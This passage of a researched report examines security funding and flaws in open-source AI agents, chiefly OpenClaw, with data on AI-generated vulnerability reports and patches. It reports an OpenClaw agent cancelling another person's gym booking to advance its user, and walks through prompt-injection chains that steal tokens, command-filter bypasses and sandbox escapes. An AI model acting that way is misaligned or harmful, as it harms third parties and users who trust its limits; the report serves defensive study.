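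Robinson suggests that one report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. A hundred reports would then take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty working weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. At that rate, a maintainer would spend at least 40 hours judging reports for each real flaw, before starting to repair it.

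Stenberg shut down curl's bounty programme. A month later he resumed accepting reports through HackerOne, a company that manages them, but without cash rewards. Bounties pay people to find flaws, but nobody had been paying for the work of checking whether the reported flaws were real. Once an agent could produce a plausible report in minutes, the reward gave people a reason to send as many as possible.

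The quality of the reports has since improved, but this has helped maintainers less than expected, because they can discard a false report but have to repair the flaw in a genuine one. Lbath and colleagues note that Stenberg described a high volume of good reports in 2026, and that 97% of reports to the encryption library wolfSSL were genuine. Public vulnerability records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Few of these records name the tool that found the flaw, so it isn't known how much of the increase is due to AI.

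What happens to a report seems to depend on how it arrives. Lbath and colleagues collected results from several programmes that send reports to open-source projects and software vendors:

| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
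| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Developers repaired five times as large a share of the flaws in one of Anthropic's two rows as in the other, possibly because somebody else had done part of the judging before the maintainer saw those reports. But the firm may also have reviewed the more serious flaws, and some flaws may have been reported too recently for anyone to have repaired them by November 2026. Maintainers were already leaving most flaws reported in bulk unrepaired before language models existed. An older automated system called syzbot reported 8,387 flaws in the Linux kernel between 2019 and 2023, and developers repaired only 26% of them within 90 days.

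Companies can more easily repair flaws they find in their own code, because the people who find the flaws and the people who can repair them work for the same employer. Lbath and colleagues mention three vendors that released many times more repairs after scanning their software with AI. An agent company with paid engineers could do the same, whereas a volunteer project would mostly receive more reports of flaws. AI may therefore make funding more important for security, although nobody has tested this on agent projects. Lbath and colleagues suggest that funders should now prioritize paying for review and repairs over finding more flaws.

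### When AI agents write the repairs

Developers also use AI to repair flaws. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of 7,643 projects with published security advisories for traces of AI use, such as a change that credits Claude as co-author. They then checked whether an advisory cited that change, and removed 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a human contributor, not the programming agent of that name.

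The final set contained 469 advisories. They made up 1.0% of the advisories GitHub had reviewed for 2025 and 4.1% of those for the first nine months of 2026. From July to September, the monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9%. The flaws were about as severe as others from the same months, so developers weren't reserving the agents for trivial problems.

The true share could be higher, since many developers don't mention the tools they use, and some projects lose these credits when they combine several changes into one. It could be lower, because an advisory sometimes cites a test or a related change along with the repair. A credit to Claude doesn't show how much of the work a person did.

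Segal and colleagues measured how long GitHub took to review each advisory after a repair, not how quickly developers repaired the flaws. The review time affects when users get an automatic alert. AI-assisted repairs made no clear difference to the wait, but it had grown for everybody. For advisories that came from a project's own GitHub page, the median rose from 0.4 days between mid-2022 and August 2025 to 6.0 days in the months the researchers compared, mostly in 2026. GitHub's reviewers apparently have more to judge as well.

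Maintainers accept many security changes written by agents, but far from all. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 such changes, submitted up to August 2025 to projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Maintainers had merged 52.4%, closed 32.4% without merging them, and left the rest open. Inactivity and missing tests were common reasons for rejection. An agent can write a repair in minutes, but the repair still has to wait for a maintainer, who may want someone to answer questions about it.

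Rabbi and colleagues also ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change set off at least one new security alert. Some of these changes may not have created a real vulnerability, because scanners raise false alarms and more than a third of the alerts concerned text-matching rules that might run slowly. Still, the result suggests that people should check agents' repairs as carefully as agents' reports.

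The tools have improved since then. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, although they had repaired only 24% of the flaws it reported. This may be because a patch saves the maintainer the hardest part of the work, or because finders write patches only for the easier flaws. At OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for selected partners, engineers later reversed only 0.53% of the changes, but that figure excludes bad repairs that nobody noticed. Lbath and colleagues found less independent evidence about AI repairs than about AI's ability to find flaws.

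### The records that would settle it

None of these studies shows who pays for security work on agents. To find out, researchers would need to know who reported each flaw, judged the report, wrote the repair and merged it, and who employed each person at the time. They would also need the dates of the private report, the first reply from a person, the release of the repair and the public advisory. For Cline, those dates would separate the 39 days when nobody acted from the half hour it took to start the repair.

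Some of this information is already public. Advisories often credit the finder, and Segal and colleagues found more than 25,000 links from advisories to specific code changes, which usually carry an author's name. But 57% of the vulnerability records published in 2026 didn't name a finder. Identifying employers is even harder, and researchers would have to ask people who they work for, because a salaried engineer may use a personal email address and a volunteer may have a day job at an unrelated company.

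Researchers should also count unrepaired flaws when they measure repair times. Otherwise, a project that repairs two easy flaws in a day and ignores eight others has an average repair time of one day. The share of flaws repaired after 30, 90 and 180 days would give users a better idea of what to expect. To learn about redesigns and defaults, researchers could check whether the same type of flaw returns within a year and whether the agent's default permissions have changed.

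Flaws that never become public are the hardest to count. If Khan had given up after his second email, no database would have recorded Cline's 39 days. GitHub handles many private reports and could publish how many go unanswered for a month, without naming the projects or describing the flaws. Researchers with access to the underlying records could compare projects run by funded companies with volunteer projects of similar popularity.

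## OpenClaw's first months: rapid growth and security work before the foundation

If investors push developers to put growth before safety, an agent developed without investors should be safer. OpenClaw is a good test of this. It became the most-starred software project on GitHub in a little over three months, apparently without venture funding, and its security record is unusually detailed because so many people have searched its code for flaws.

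### From side project to OpenAI

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded the software company PSPDFKit, released OpenClaw under the name Clawdbot on 24 November 2025. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a weekend project. It ran on a Mac, took instructions through WhatsApp and carried them out by running commands and changing files. It attracted only modest attention for its first two months.

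On 27 January 2026, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot because Anthropic had objected that "Clawd" sounded like Claude. Two days later he renamed it again, to OpenClaw. The new name came with support for more models and messaging services, and ClawHub, a registry where people could publish add-ons. Within four days the project had gained 60,000 stars. It reached 250,829 on 3 March, overtaking React, a popular tool for building web pages, and had more than 360,000 by late April.

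The project grew from one contributor to more than 1,800 over the same months. According to Li and colleagues, it had no steering committee or security response team in January and February, and nobody had to review an add-on before it appeared on ClawHub. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source.

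Accounts of the period before that mention no investor, employer or grant. Steinberger seems to have supported the project himself, largely with his own time, while users paid for the computers and models they ran it on. He may still have had commercial motives, since he had built a company before and OpenClaw led to a job at OpenAI within three months. But there is no sign that anyone owned a share of the project or set a growth target for it.

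Steinberger doesn't seem to have used his freedom from investors to improve security. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, he admitted that he had "vibe-coded" the program within weeks, letting an AI model write most of the code. He did little testing and gave little attention to security. Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, reports that he also warned users that OpenClaw wasn't a polished product.

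Many people installed it anyway. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln checked a few dozen installations reachable over the internet and found eight with no protection. OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same computer. Some owners used a second program to pass outside traffic to OpenClaw, and if they got the settings wrong, all of that traffic looked local. One owner had left the code for linking a new phone to their Signal account on a public server, where anyone could have used it to take over the account.

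### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, the Texas A&M researchers who studied OpenClaw's username checks, collected all 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February, about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 came in March and the first half of April.

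| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging adapters | Receive messages from services such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | Decides which commands may run without asking | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool requests | Turn the model's choices into actions on files or web pages | 69 | 14.7% |
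| Sandbox | Keeps the agent's actions away from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Load add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's prompt | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 advisories concern the prompt, although prompt injection is the danger people most often associate with agents. Suwansathit and colleagues still consider prompt injection important, because an attacker who controls what the model reads can get it to request an action that the rest of the software would treat as legitimate.

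More than half of the advisories date from March and April, when Steinberger already worked for OpenAI, but the flaws were often older. OpenClaw is therefore better evidence about the code an unfunded developer wrote than about how quickly an unfunded project fixes its code.

### Why repairs left the cause in place

The study's main finding is that each part of OpenClaw decided for itself what to trust. Three flaws in and around the gateway show how an attacker could take advantage of this:

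1. A tool request could name any address as the gateway. If a planted instruction made the model name the attacker's server, OpenClaw connected to it and sent its access token, a kind of password.
2. The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway as an authorised operator.
3. An operator could change the list of approved commands from a distance. The attacker could add a program to the list, and OpenClaw would then run it on the user's computer.

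Each step relied on a fairly reasonable assumption, such as that one part of the program would receive a valid address from another, or that an operator should have wide powers. The developers fixed each step in a separate change, which broke this chain. But other parts of the program still handled decisions separately, so an attacker could look for a different combination of steps.

Command approval had a similar problem within a single component. OpenClaw checked whether a command was safe by its text. It allowed `sort`, which puts lines in order, but banned the option `--compress-program`, which makes `sort` start another program. OpenClaw didn't block the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, which `sort` also accepts. Attackers could also get past the check by splitting a command over two lines, or by starting it through busybox, a program that contains many smaller ones. Developers fixed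 these as three unrelated bugs between 22 and 24 February. Suwansathit and colleagues think a longer list of banned options won't solve the problem, and that OpenClaw has to work out what the computer will do with a command.

Some repairs took much more work than deleting the username checks. OpenClaw's sandbox relied on Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers, and passed its settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could change those settings could give the sandboxed agent control of Docker, and through it the whole computer. Users had only Docker's default protections until the fix, which added 691 lines of code and removed six.

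The developers did sometimes fix a cause shared by several flaws. When one agent sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who had tricked the first agent could command the second. The fix labels each message with its origin, and other parts of the program can check that label too.

Some independent evidence suggests that OpenClaw's later security flaws mostly resembled its earlier ones. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote search rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The rules caught 66.8% of the later flaws with one scanning program and 75.1% with another, almost the same rates as for the original advisories. The scanners' standard rules caught 21.7% and 13.8%. Many of the later flaws had probably been in the code from the beginning, so the resemblance doesn't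 mean developers kept making the same mistakes. The rules also raised so many false alarms on current code that people had to check the results by hand, and rules that flag a lot of code will catch a lot of flaws anyway.

### Counting flaws and measuring danger

Zhang and colleagues report that 602 advisories had been published by 15 May. According to Li and colleagues, public trackers listed only a little over 100 advisories and about ten CVE numbers in April, when the Texas A&M researchers had already counted 470 advisories.

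The trackers counted different things. A project can publish an advisory on its own GitHub page without requesting a CVE number, and a tracker may leave out flaws without one or combine several related flaws. Some databases also wait for a review. *Agents on the Patch Path* cites a study by Segal and colleagues of 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database from 2019 to 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed only 23,563.

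The total number of reports received is much higher. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, an unofficial summary of a talk by Steinberger, gives 1,142, or 16.6 a day. The project had published 469 of these and closed about 60%. Steinberger said AI tools had generated most of the reports. If each took the two to eight hours that Christopher Robinson suggested, between six and 23 people would have had to work full time to judge them all as they arrived.

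A project that ignored its reports would publish no advisories and might look safer than OpenClaw. Severity scores can also mislead. Steinberger cited a flaw with the maximum score of 10 that affected an iPhone app the project hadn't released. He has an interest in playing such flaws down, but Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, supports the general point. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of CVEs had risen sharply while the number of flaws attackers exploit had not.

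Advisories also miss harm that involves neither an attacker nor a flaw in OpenClaw's code. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a full gym class in Australia. The agent found that the booking website let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the first person on the waiting list, and told its user that they had moved up from fourth to third.

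### Who reported the flaws and who repaired them

Outsiders found many of the flaws. Researchers at the security firm Oasis discovered that a malicious web page could take control of the agent by repeatedly guessing OpenClaw's password, and the user only had to visit the page. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that the project fixed this within 24 hours. In the release notes reproduced in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, the developers thank an outsider known only as tdjackey for reporting a flaw that let one container join another's network. They blocked this by default, and users who still want it must turn on a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

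Contributors wrote some of the security fixes. In *Security Hardening in v2026.2.13*, Steinberger (2026) counts more than 20 security changes from "contributors across the community" in a single release. The post appeared under his name on a site outside the project's domain. One of the changes blocked several dangerous tools from a connection that other programs use, unless the owner allows them. Release notes for the next day's version, *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.14*, also credit individual contributors for non-security fixes.

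This doesn't show how the work was divided overall or who was paid for it. For example, GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-32046* links a sandbox flaw to the two code changes that repaired it. Those changes carry an account name, which doesn't show who employed the author. Zhang and colleagues couldn't recover a code change for 130 of the 602 advisories. Those flaws may also have been repaired, but the public record doesn't show who did it.

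Steinberger complained that some of the reports were "AI-generated slop that takes me hours to sift through", according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The project now asks on its security page for reports from researchers who have checked and understood what they are reporting.

Developers also had to keep fixes from breaking existing installations. The change that stopped OpenClaw from accepting Telegram usernames would have locked out any friend a user had listed by username, so they wrote a tool that looks up the permanent number behind each username and updates the settings.

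### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An OpenClaw skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches the agent a new task. OpenClaw puts these instructions into the model's prompt with the same authority as the owner's instructions. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined the code, OpenClaw didn't check whether a skill came from its claimed source or whether anyone had altered it.

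A skill called yahoofinance supposedly provided stock prices. Its instructions listed a program called openclawcli as a prerequisite, and the agent would pass this on to the user as a normal installation step. On Windows, the user downloaded an encrypted archive and ran what was inside. On a Mac, they pasted a command that fetched a script from the attacker's server. The skill itself contained no stock-price function and no harmful program, so a scanner that checked only the skill would have found little wrong. Because the user ran the program themselves, OpenClaw's command approval and sandbox could not stop it.

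The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious, about 12%. Li and colleagues report that the total rose to 1,184 as the investigation of the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, widened. Fixing OpenClaw's own code couldn't remove this danger, because the malicious skills used a feature as its developers had intended.

People responded mainly with scanners and add-ons. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study in which the virus-scanning service VirusTotal, automatic code analysis and a tool called SkillSpector gave conflicting results on ClawHub skills. Users therefore can't rely on a single reassuring result.

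In February 2026, the security company Adversa AI published SecureClaw, a free open-source tool that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation and can tighten its settings. Adversa co-founder Alex Polyakov told Help Net Security (*SecureClaw*, 2026) that most competing tools were skills, so a prompt injection could make the agent ignore them. SecureClaw puts part of its protection in a plugin that enforces rules in code. But users have to download it separately, and those most at risk are probably the least likely to install it.

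### Hardened versions

Companies soon saw a market in fixing OpenClaw's weaknesses, because businesses wanted the agent without the risk. The MIT licence lets anyone build a product on the code without sharing improvements. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives and found that their developers mostly changed security, how the agent runs, and where it runs. They also compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and had security fit for a large company.

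The chip company NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, which has its own sandbox, for OpenClaw users, and Genspark offers a version called Genspark Claw. Commercial versions are not necessarily secure. According to the summary of Steinberger's talk, an AI security tool broke out of NemoClaw's sandbox in 30 minutes.

It is unclear how much of this work has gone back into OpenClaw's shared code. The best evidence is Steinberger's statement that NVIDIA also gave the project full-time help with security. Help from NVIDIA's staff would benefit everyone who uses OpenClaw, but it doesn't mean that NemoClaw's protections were added to OpenClaw itself. There is no similar evidence that Genspark contributed. SecureClaw is open source, so the core developers could adopt its checks, although Adversa AI designed it as an add-on.

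A company that sells a safer OpenClaw has mixed incentives to share its security work with the free project. If it contributes small fixes, it doesn't have to reapply them to each new version. But customers choose its product for its main protections, and it would lose some of that advantage if the free version had them too.

### OpenClaw 2.0 and the record to November 2026

OpenClaw released version 2.0 at the end of August 2026. In its announcement, OpenClaw credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and says the release contains about half of all the changes ever merged. The developers had published 106 releases in 230 days, then went almost seven weeks without one while they reworked the program's core and their release process. This might have given them time to address some of the shared causes, but a fix merged early in that period would have reached most users weeks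 later unless they published it separately.

The announcement is mainly about easier installation and a new browser app. The security defaults have improved in some respects:

- The installer stops if the chosen settings would expose OpenClaw to a network without a login. This deals directly with the kind of open installation O'Reilly found.
- A new sandbox can contain untrusted code, but it is off by default.
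- OpenClaw can keep passwords and keys in a protected store on the user's computer, but doesn't encrypt them there.

The last two points come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises a critical report in The Register. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) adds that several people with different permissions can now share one agent. The developers warn that these permissions are not a security boundary, so a company shouldn't rely on them to keep employees' data private from one another.

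An unencrypted store is a bigger problem in an agent than in most programs, because someone who tricks the agent may be able to make it read the file. The sandbox would help, but it is off by default and most people don't change default settings. Convenience and safety would have conflicted here even without investors. A sandbox can stop tasks from working, and 2.0 was supposed to make OpenClaw easier to use, so the project had a reason to leave it off.

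Reports continued through the autumn. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) confirmed 180 concrete security concerns among the problem reports on OpenClaw's GitHub page. At the time of collection, 137 of these were closed and 43 were still open, though closing a report doesn't necessarily mean the flaw was fixed. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still presented the agent as a major challenge for companies. More people now work on OpenClaw's security, and new installations have safer settings, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much harder it has become to attack.

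### Four explanations for OpenClaw's flaws

A shortage of money is a weak explanation for how the flaws got into the code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how in 2025 their team at IBM Research broke into two closed commercial agents, whose developers had to meet stricter coding standards and go through formal reviews. One agent, which suggested repairs for problems reported on GitHub, had a list of approved commands much like OpenClaw's. The list allowed `find`, which searches for files, and banned its `-exec` option, which starts another program, but did not ban `-ok`, which does nearly the same thing. The agent's developers also told the testers that a user who assigned it a problem had consented to anything it then did.

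Such mistakes in two commercial products show that salaries and reviews don't reliably prevent them, though two cases are too few to establish how common they are in funded projects. The volunteers behind Auto-GPT had also let code escape its sandbox in 2023. Money probably mattered more after release, when somebody had to judge over a thousand reports, review skills and write a common set of security rules. A project with one core developer could hardly do all of that.

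Rapid adoption explains why the flaws mattered so much. An insecure program with a hundred users mostly puts only those users at risk, and few attackers would bother to write malicious skills for it. Growth also brought in hundreds of contributors before the project had rules for them. Li and colleagues blame this mismatch between fast development and slow security governance. But Steinberger had written much of the program before it became popular, so growth can't explain all of the flaws.

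Weak architecture best explains why similar flaws appeared in so many places. Steinberger chose that architecture while building the program quickly and by himself, and a larger team or a slower schedule might have produced a better design. In that case, money and speed would also be indirect causes of the flaws.

Many of the advisories exist because researchers examined OpenClaw unusually closely. The first wave came from a coordinated audit, and later ones came from a growing number of researchers, many using AI tools. Other agents might have hundreds of undiscovered flaws. But the flaws found in OpenClaw were already in its code, and the malicious skills and open installations were dangerous whether or not anyone published an advisory.

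OpenClaw's early record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the absence of investor pressure does not by itself make a project safe. Steinberger had no growth target, yet he released a powerful agent with little testing. The record is much weaker evidence about what investors would have changed. They might have paid for a security team, or rushed the project even more.

### Comparing OpenClaw with its derivatives

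Researchers could use OpenClaw's derivatives to separate these explanations, because they started with the same code. They could compare versions maintained by funded companies with volunteer versions that had similar numbers of users, and measure how long each took to fix the flaws it inherited. If the funded versions were much faster, that would be evidence that money matters for repairs. Companies may have chosen to build on versions that were already well maintained, so researchers should also check each funded version's record before it got funding.

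One team could measure the effect of scrutiny by spending the same number of hours attacking OpenClaw and each of several similar but less famous agents, counting only the flaws it can exploit. If it found about as many flaws in the others, OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories would mostly reflect how many people had looked for them. The team could also test agents that check every message and command in one shared place. If those agents had fewer flaws at a similar level of funding, that would support the view that architecture explains the difference.

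Comparing versions of OpenClaw could help show whether rapid growth caused its security flaws. The same team could test the December 2025 version of Clawdbot, a March 2026 version and version 2.0, with the same features switched on in each. If the December version already had most of the March version's flaws per thousand lines of code, rapid adoption didn't cause them. A sharp rise between the two would make the rush of users and contributors a much more likely cause.

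## Corporate sponsorship, foundations and shared security funds

Within about eight months of its release, OpenClaw had a foundation, ten paid staff and help from several of the world's largest technology companies, none of which owns a share of the project. This makes it a good test of whether funding is safer for an open-source agent when no single investor controls the project.

Steinberger could have raised venture funding instead. In February 2026, he wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that countless people were approaching him, some asking how they could invest. He thought OpenClaw could become a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building one and didn't want to do it again. OpenAI, where he took a job, was already sponsoring the project by then, so OpenClaw's period without corporate support ended by mid-February at the latest.

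### What the OpenClaw Foundation receives

The OpenClaw Foundation, announced in July 2026, is an American non-profit with 501(c)(3) status. It employs six engineers and four people who handle partnerships, finance, the community and recruitment. One of the engineers is its chief architect, Vincent Koc, who had joined the project as a contributor. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Koc recalls that Steinberger ignored him at first, so he worked on security to get noticed.

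Most public information about the foundation's supporters comes from an announcement by the foundation, which has an interest in making the list look impressive. The table sorts OpenClaw's statements by the kind of help each supporter gives.

| Supporter | Money | Staff | Services and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Major donor | Claw Labs, a team led by Steinberger | Use of its models, and Codex Security, a tool for finding flaws |
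| University of Michigan | Largest donor | None mentioned | A research institute for agents |
| Red Hat | None mentioned | A team that includes a core developer | None mentioned |
| Tencent | None mentioned | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub | A direct line to its security team for sharing vulnerability reports |
| Microsoft | None mentioned | Engineers who contribute code | A companion app for Windows |
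| NVIDIA | None mentioned | None mentioned | NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a protected environment |

A company may have contributed even where the table has a gap. Steinberger has credited NVIDIA with full-time help on security, and OpenClaw's README from August 2026 lists the company as a sponsor.

Tencent's help is the most clearly related to safety because it includes people assigned to security and to ClawHub, where attackers had published malicious skills. Microsoft's help is harder to classify. Microsoft has a reason to repair OpenClaw's code because its own product, Scout, uses it, but a Windows app mainly makes the agent more convenient.

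The foundation hasn't said how much each donor gave. If OpenAI pays a tenth of the budget, the foundation could probably manage without that money, but if OpenAI pays half, the engineers' jobs depend on it. The largest donor is a university, which is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't sell a competing agent.

### Who makes the decisions

OpenClaw promises to be open and independent, but it also says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", and Peter Steinberger works for OpenAI. This was already the plan in March, when This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026) introduced an interview with Dave Morin, who was helping to set up the foundation, by saying that Steinberger would retain "directional control".

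Many open-source projects have a founder who makes the final decisions, and Steinberger knows the code better than any new committee would. But he works for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in some of those decisions. Suppose OpenClaw's developers found that a competitor's model resisted prompt injection much better than OpenAI's. A neutral project might recommend that model to new users, which would cost OpenAI sales. Steinberger might well recommend it anyway, but if he didn't, users would have trouble telling whether he had a good technical reason.

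Users have some protection, but it mostly covers access to the code. The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent. The project's MIT licence names the foundation as the copyright holder, and Dmitrenko found far fewer licence changes and similar events among foundation projects than among venture-backed ones. None of this determines which flaws the engineers fix first or which settings a new user gets.

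A foundation's bylaws can show how much power its sponsors have. The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after cloud software, publishes bylaws that divide its members into Individual, Gold and Platinum classes. Its board may create another class but must amend the bylaws to give that class a vote. The Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language, also publishes rules that separate voting members from non-voting ones. OpenClaw's announcement included neither bylaws nor a full list of board members. Users would want to know how directors get their seats, whether a donation can buy one, and whether anybody can overrule Steinberger.

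Red Hat's role in the OpenClaw Foundation is unclear. The company has called itself a founding member, but Watt (2026) uses the word "sponsors" in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The distinction matters because foundation members, unlike most sponsors, often vote for the board.

The foundation also has a connection to venture investing. AI Engineer's *OpenClaw* names Morin as the foundation's chairperson, and he founded the investment firm Offline Ventures. Offline Holdings is one of the four major donors OpenClaw names, and the shared name suggests a link between the two, though OpenClaw doesn't describe one. Nobody can buy shares in the foundation, but an investor could profit from startups that build on its software. That is a good reason to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

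No public dispute between OpenClaw and a sponsor seems to have tested these arrangements yet. The best-documented conflict is with users, who complained when the developers tightened restrictions on the folders an agent could work in. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to make the agent both convenient and "safe enough as a default". Sponsors could take either side, since a company that sells to banks might want stricter defaults than one that wants as many users as possible.

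OpenClaw depends less on a single company than Linkerd did when the company that employed all its core developers stopped publishing stable releases for free. Of the seven OpenClaw maintainers GitHub interviewed, two work for the foundation, one for OpenAI, one for Red Hat and three for smaller companies. If any one of these employers stopped supporting the project, the maintainers at the others could probably keep publishing releases.

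### The $12.5 million pledge

Companies can also pay for security work across many projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 17 March that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI would give $12.5 million in total. Two Linux Foundation programmes manage the money: Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for security work, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

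AWS, whose share is $2.5 million, writes that the investing companies work with maintainers and security specialists to direct the funds to the most critical projects. Alpha-Omega has previously paid for full-time security engineers, audits and safer ways of publishing releases. It made more than 70 earlier grants totaling more than $20 million, or roughly $290,000 each, which could pay an engineer for a year or more.

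AWS credits the 2025 grants with several results. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, fixed two serious flaws. The Python Software Foundation improved malware detection in the registry where Python developers publish packages, and the Eclipse Foundation repaired flaws in a registry of add-ons for code editors. These grants predate the new pledge, so the results only suggest what it might achieve.

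None of the recipients AWS mentions develops an agent, but agents depend on some of this software. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, for example, so its users may be safer when Node.js maintainers fix a flaw. They would still be exposed to prompt injection and to mistakes in OpenClaw's own code.

The $12.5 million pledge is also small for its stated ambition. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, wants to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split equally among 200,000 projects, the money comes to $62.50 each. The programme can reach that many only through shared tools, or it can pay people to work on a few projects. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), who both work at Google, explain that the company wants the money to help get fixes to users as well as find flaws.

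### GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub launched a fund in late 2024 that gives smaller amounts directly to projects. Its backers include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the venture firm Mayfield and GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The fund pays each project $10,000 and gives up to three of the project's developers three weeks of security training. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, a project gets $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of the six- and twelve-month check-ins. The payments depend on verified security improvements.

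GitHub has a large say in which projects join its Secure Open Source Fund. It invited both AutoGPT and OpenClaw. *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*, from the electric-car charging project evcc, says that GitHub approached the developers, who then applied, and a committee selected them.

Three AutoGPT team members attended the training in March 2025, 17 months after the company announced its venture investment. AutoGPT (2025) announced its participation that August. The benefits it lists, such as better policies, are changes to how a team works. They don't show how many flaws the team repaired or whether users became safer.

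It is also unclear how much of AutoGPT's code the programme covered. CAMEL-AI's *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain* lists GravitasML as the participating AutoGPT project, not the platform that the company sells. One of the three people who attended appears to be Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer. In May 2026, he explained in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* how he uses written instructions and automatic checks to control changes submitted by AI agents. AutoGPT had about 150 proposed changes waiting at the time. He may have learned some of this from the fund, but he could equally have worked it out while dealing with the backlog.

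If the training did improve AutoGPT's security, it led to improvements that the company hadn't already made with its $12 million. A venture-backed company could easily afford $10,000, so the instruction, the contact with GitHub's specialists and the deadline were probably worth more to it than the money.

CAMEL-AI, a framework for building groups of cooperating agents, gave a more detailed account of its changes. Its developers:

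- set up CodeQL, GitHub's program for finding flaws, to check every proposed change
- turned on a scanner that looks for passwords and keys left in the code
- published instructions for reporting a flaw and wrote a plan for responding to one
- strengthened the controls that make an agent wait for human approval before a risky action

The approval controls are the most relevant to agents because they can limit the damage even when an attacker has manipulated the model. CAMEL-AI left prompt injection itself for later research.

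OpenClaw took part in the fourth session with several other agent projects, including LangChain and Nasiko. OpenClaw's developers wrote an incident response plan and audited their GitHub workflows, the automatic jobs that test and publish code. The audit deals with the kind of weakness that let an intruder publish a tampered version of Cline.

According to CAMEL-AI, the first 71 projects in the fund fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities that CodeQL had flagged, or about 15 each. This is a better sign of progress than the number of projects with a new policy. But CodeQL finds minor problems as well as serious ones, and the figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the projects would have fixed anyway. GitHub had earlier reported a 78% increase in the adoption of security practices and features after a trial of similar training. That result shows only that developers started using them.

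### Patch the Planet

OpenAI provides people and software through Patch the Planet, which it started in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists nine initial participants, none of which is an agent project. They include curl, the programming language Go and the messaging system NATS. Maintainers can apply to join.

The work starts with a conversation about what the maintainers need. Engineers from Trail of Bits then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. Before reporting them, the engineers reproduce each flaw by hand, remove duplicates and check how serious each one is. They also write patches and tests, while the maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. Participating projects get ChatGPT Pro and credits to use OpenAI's models, and some get Codex Security.

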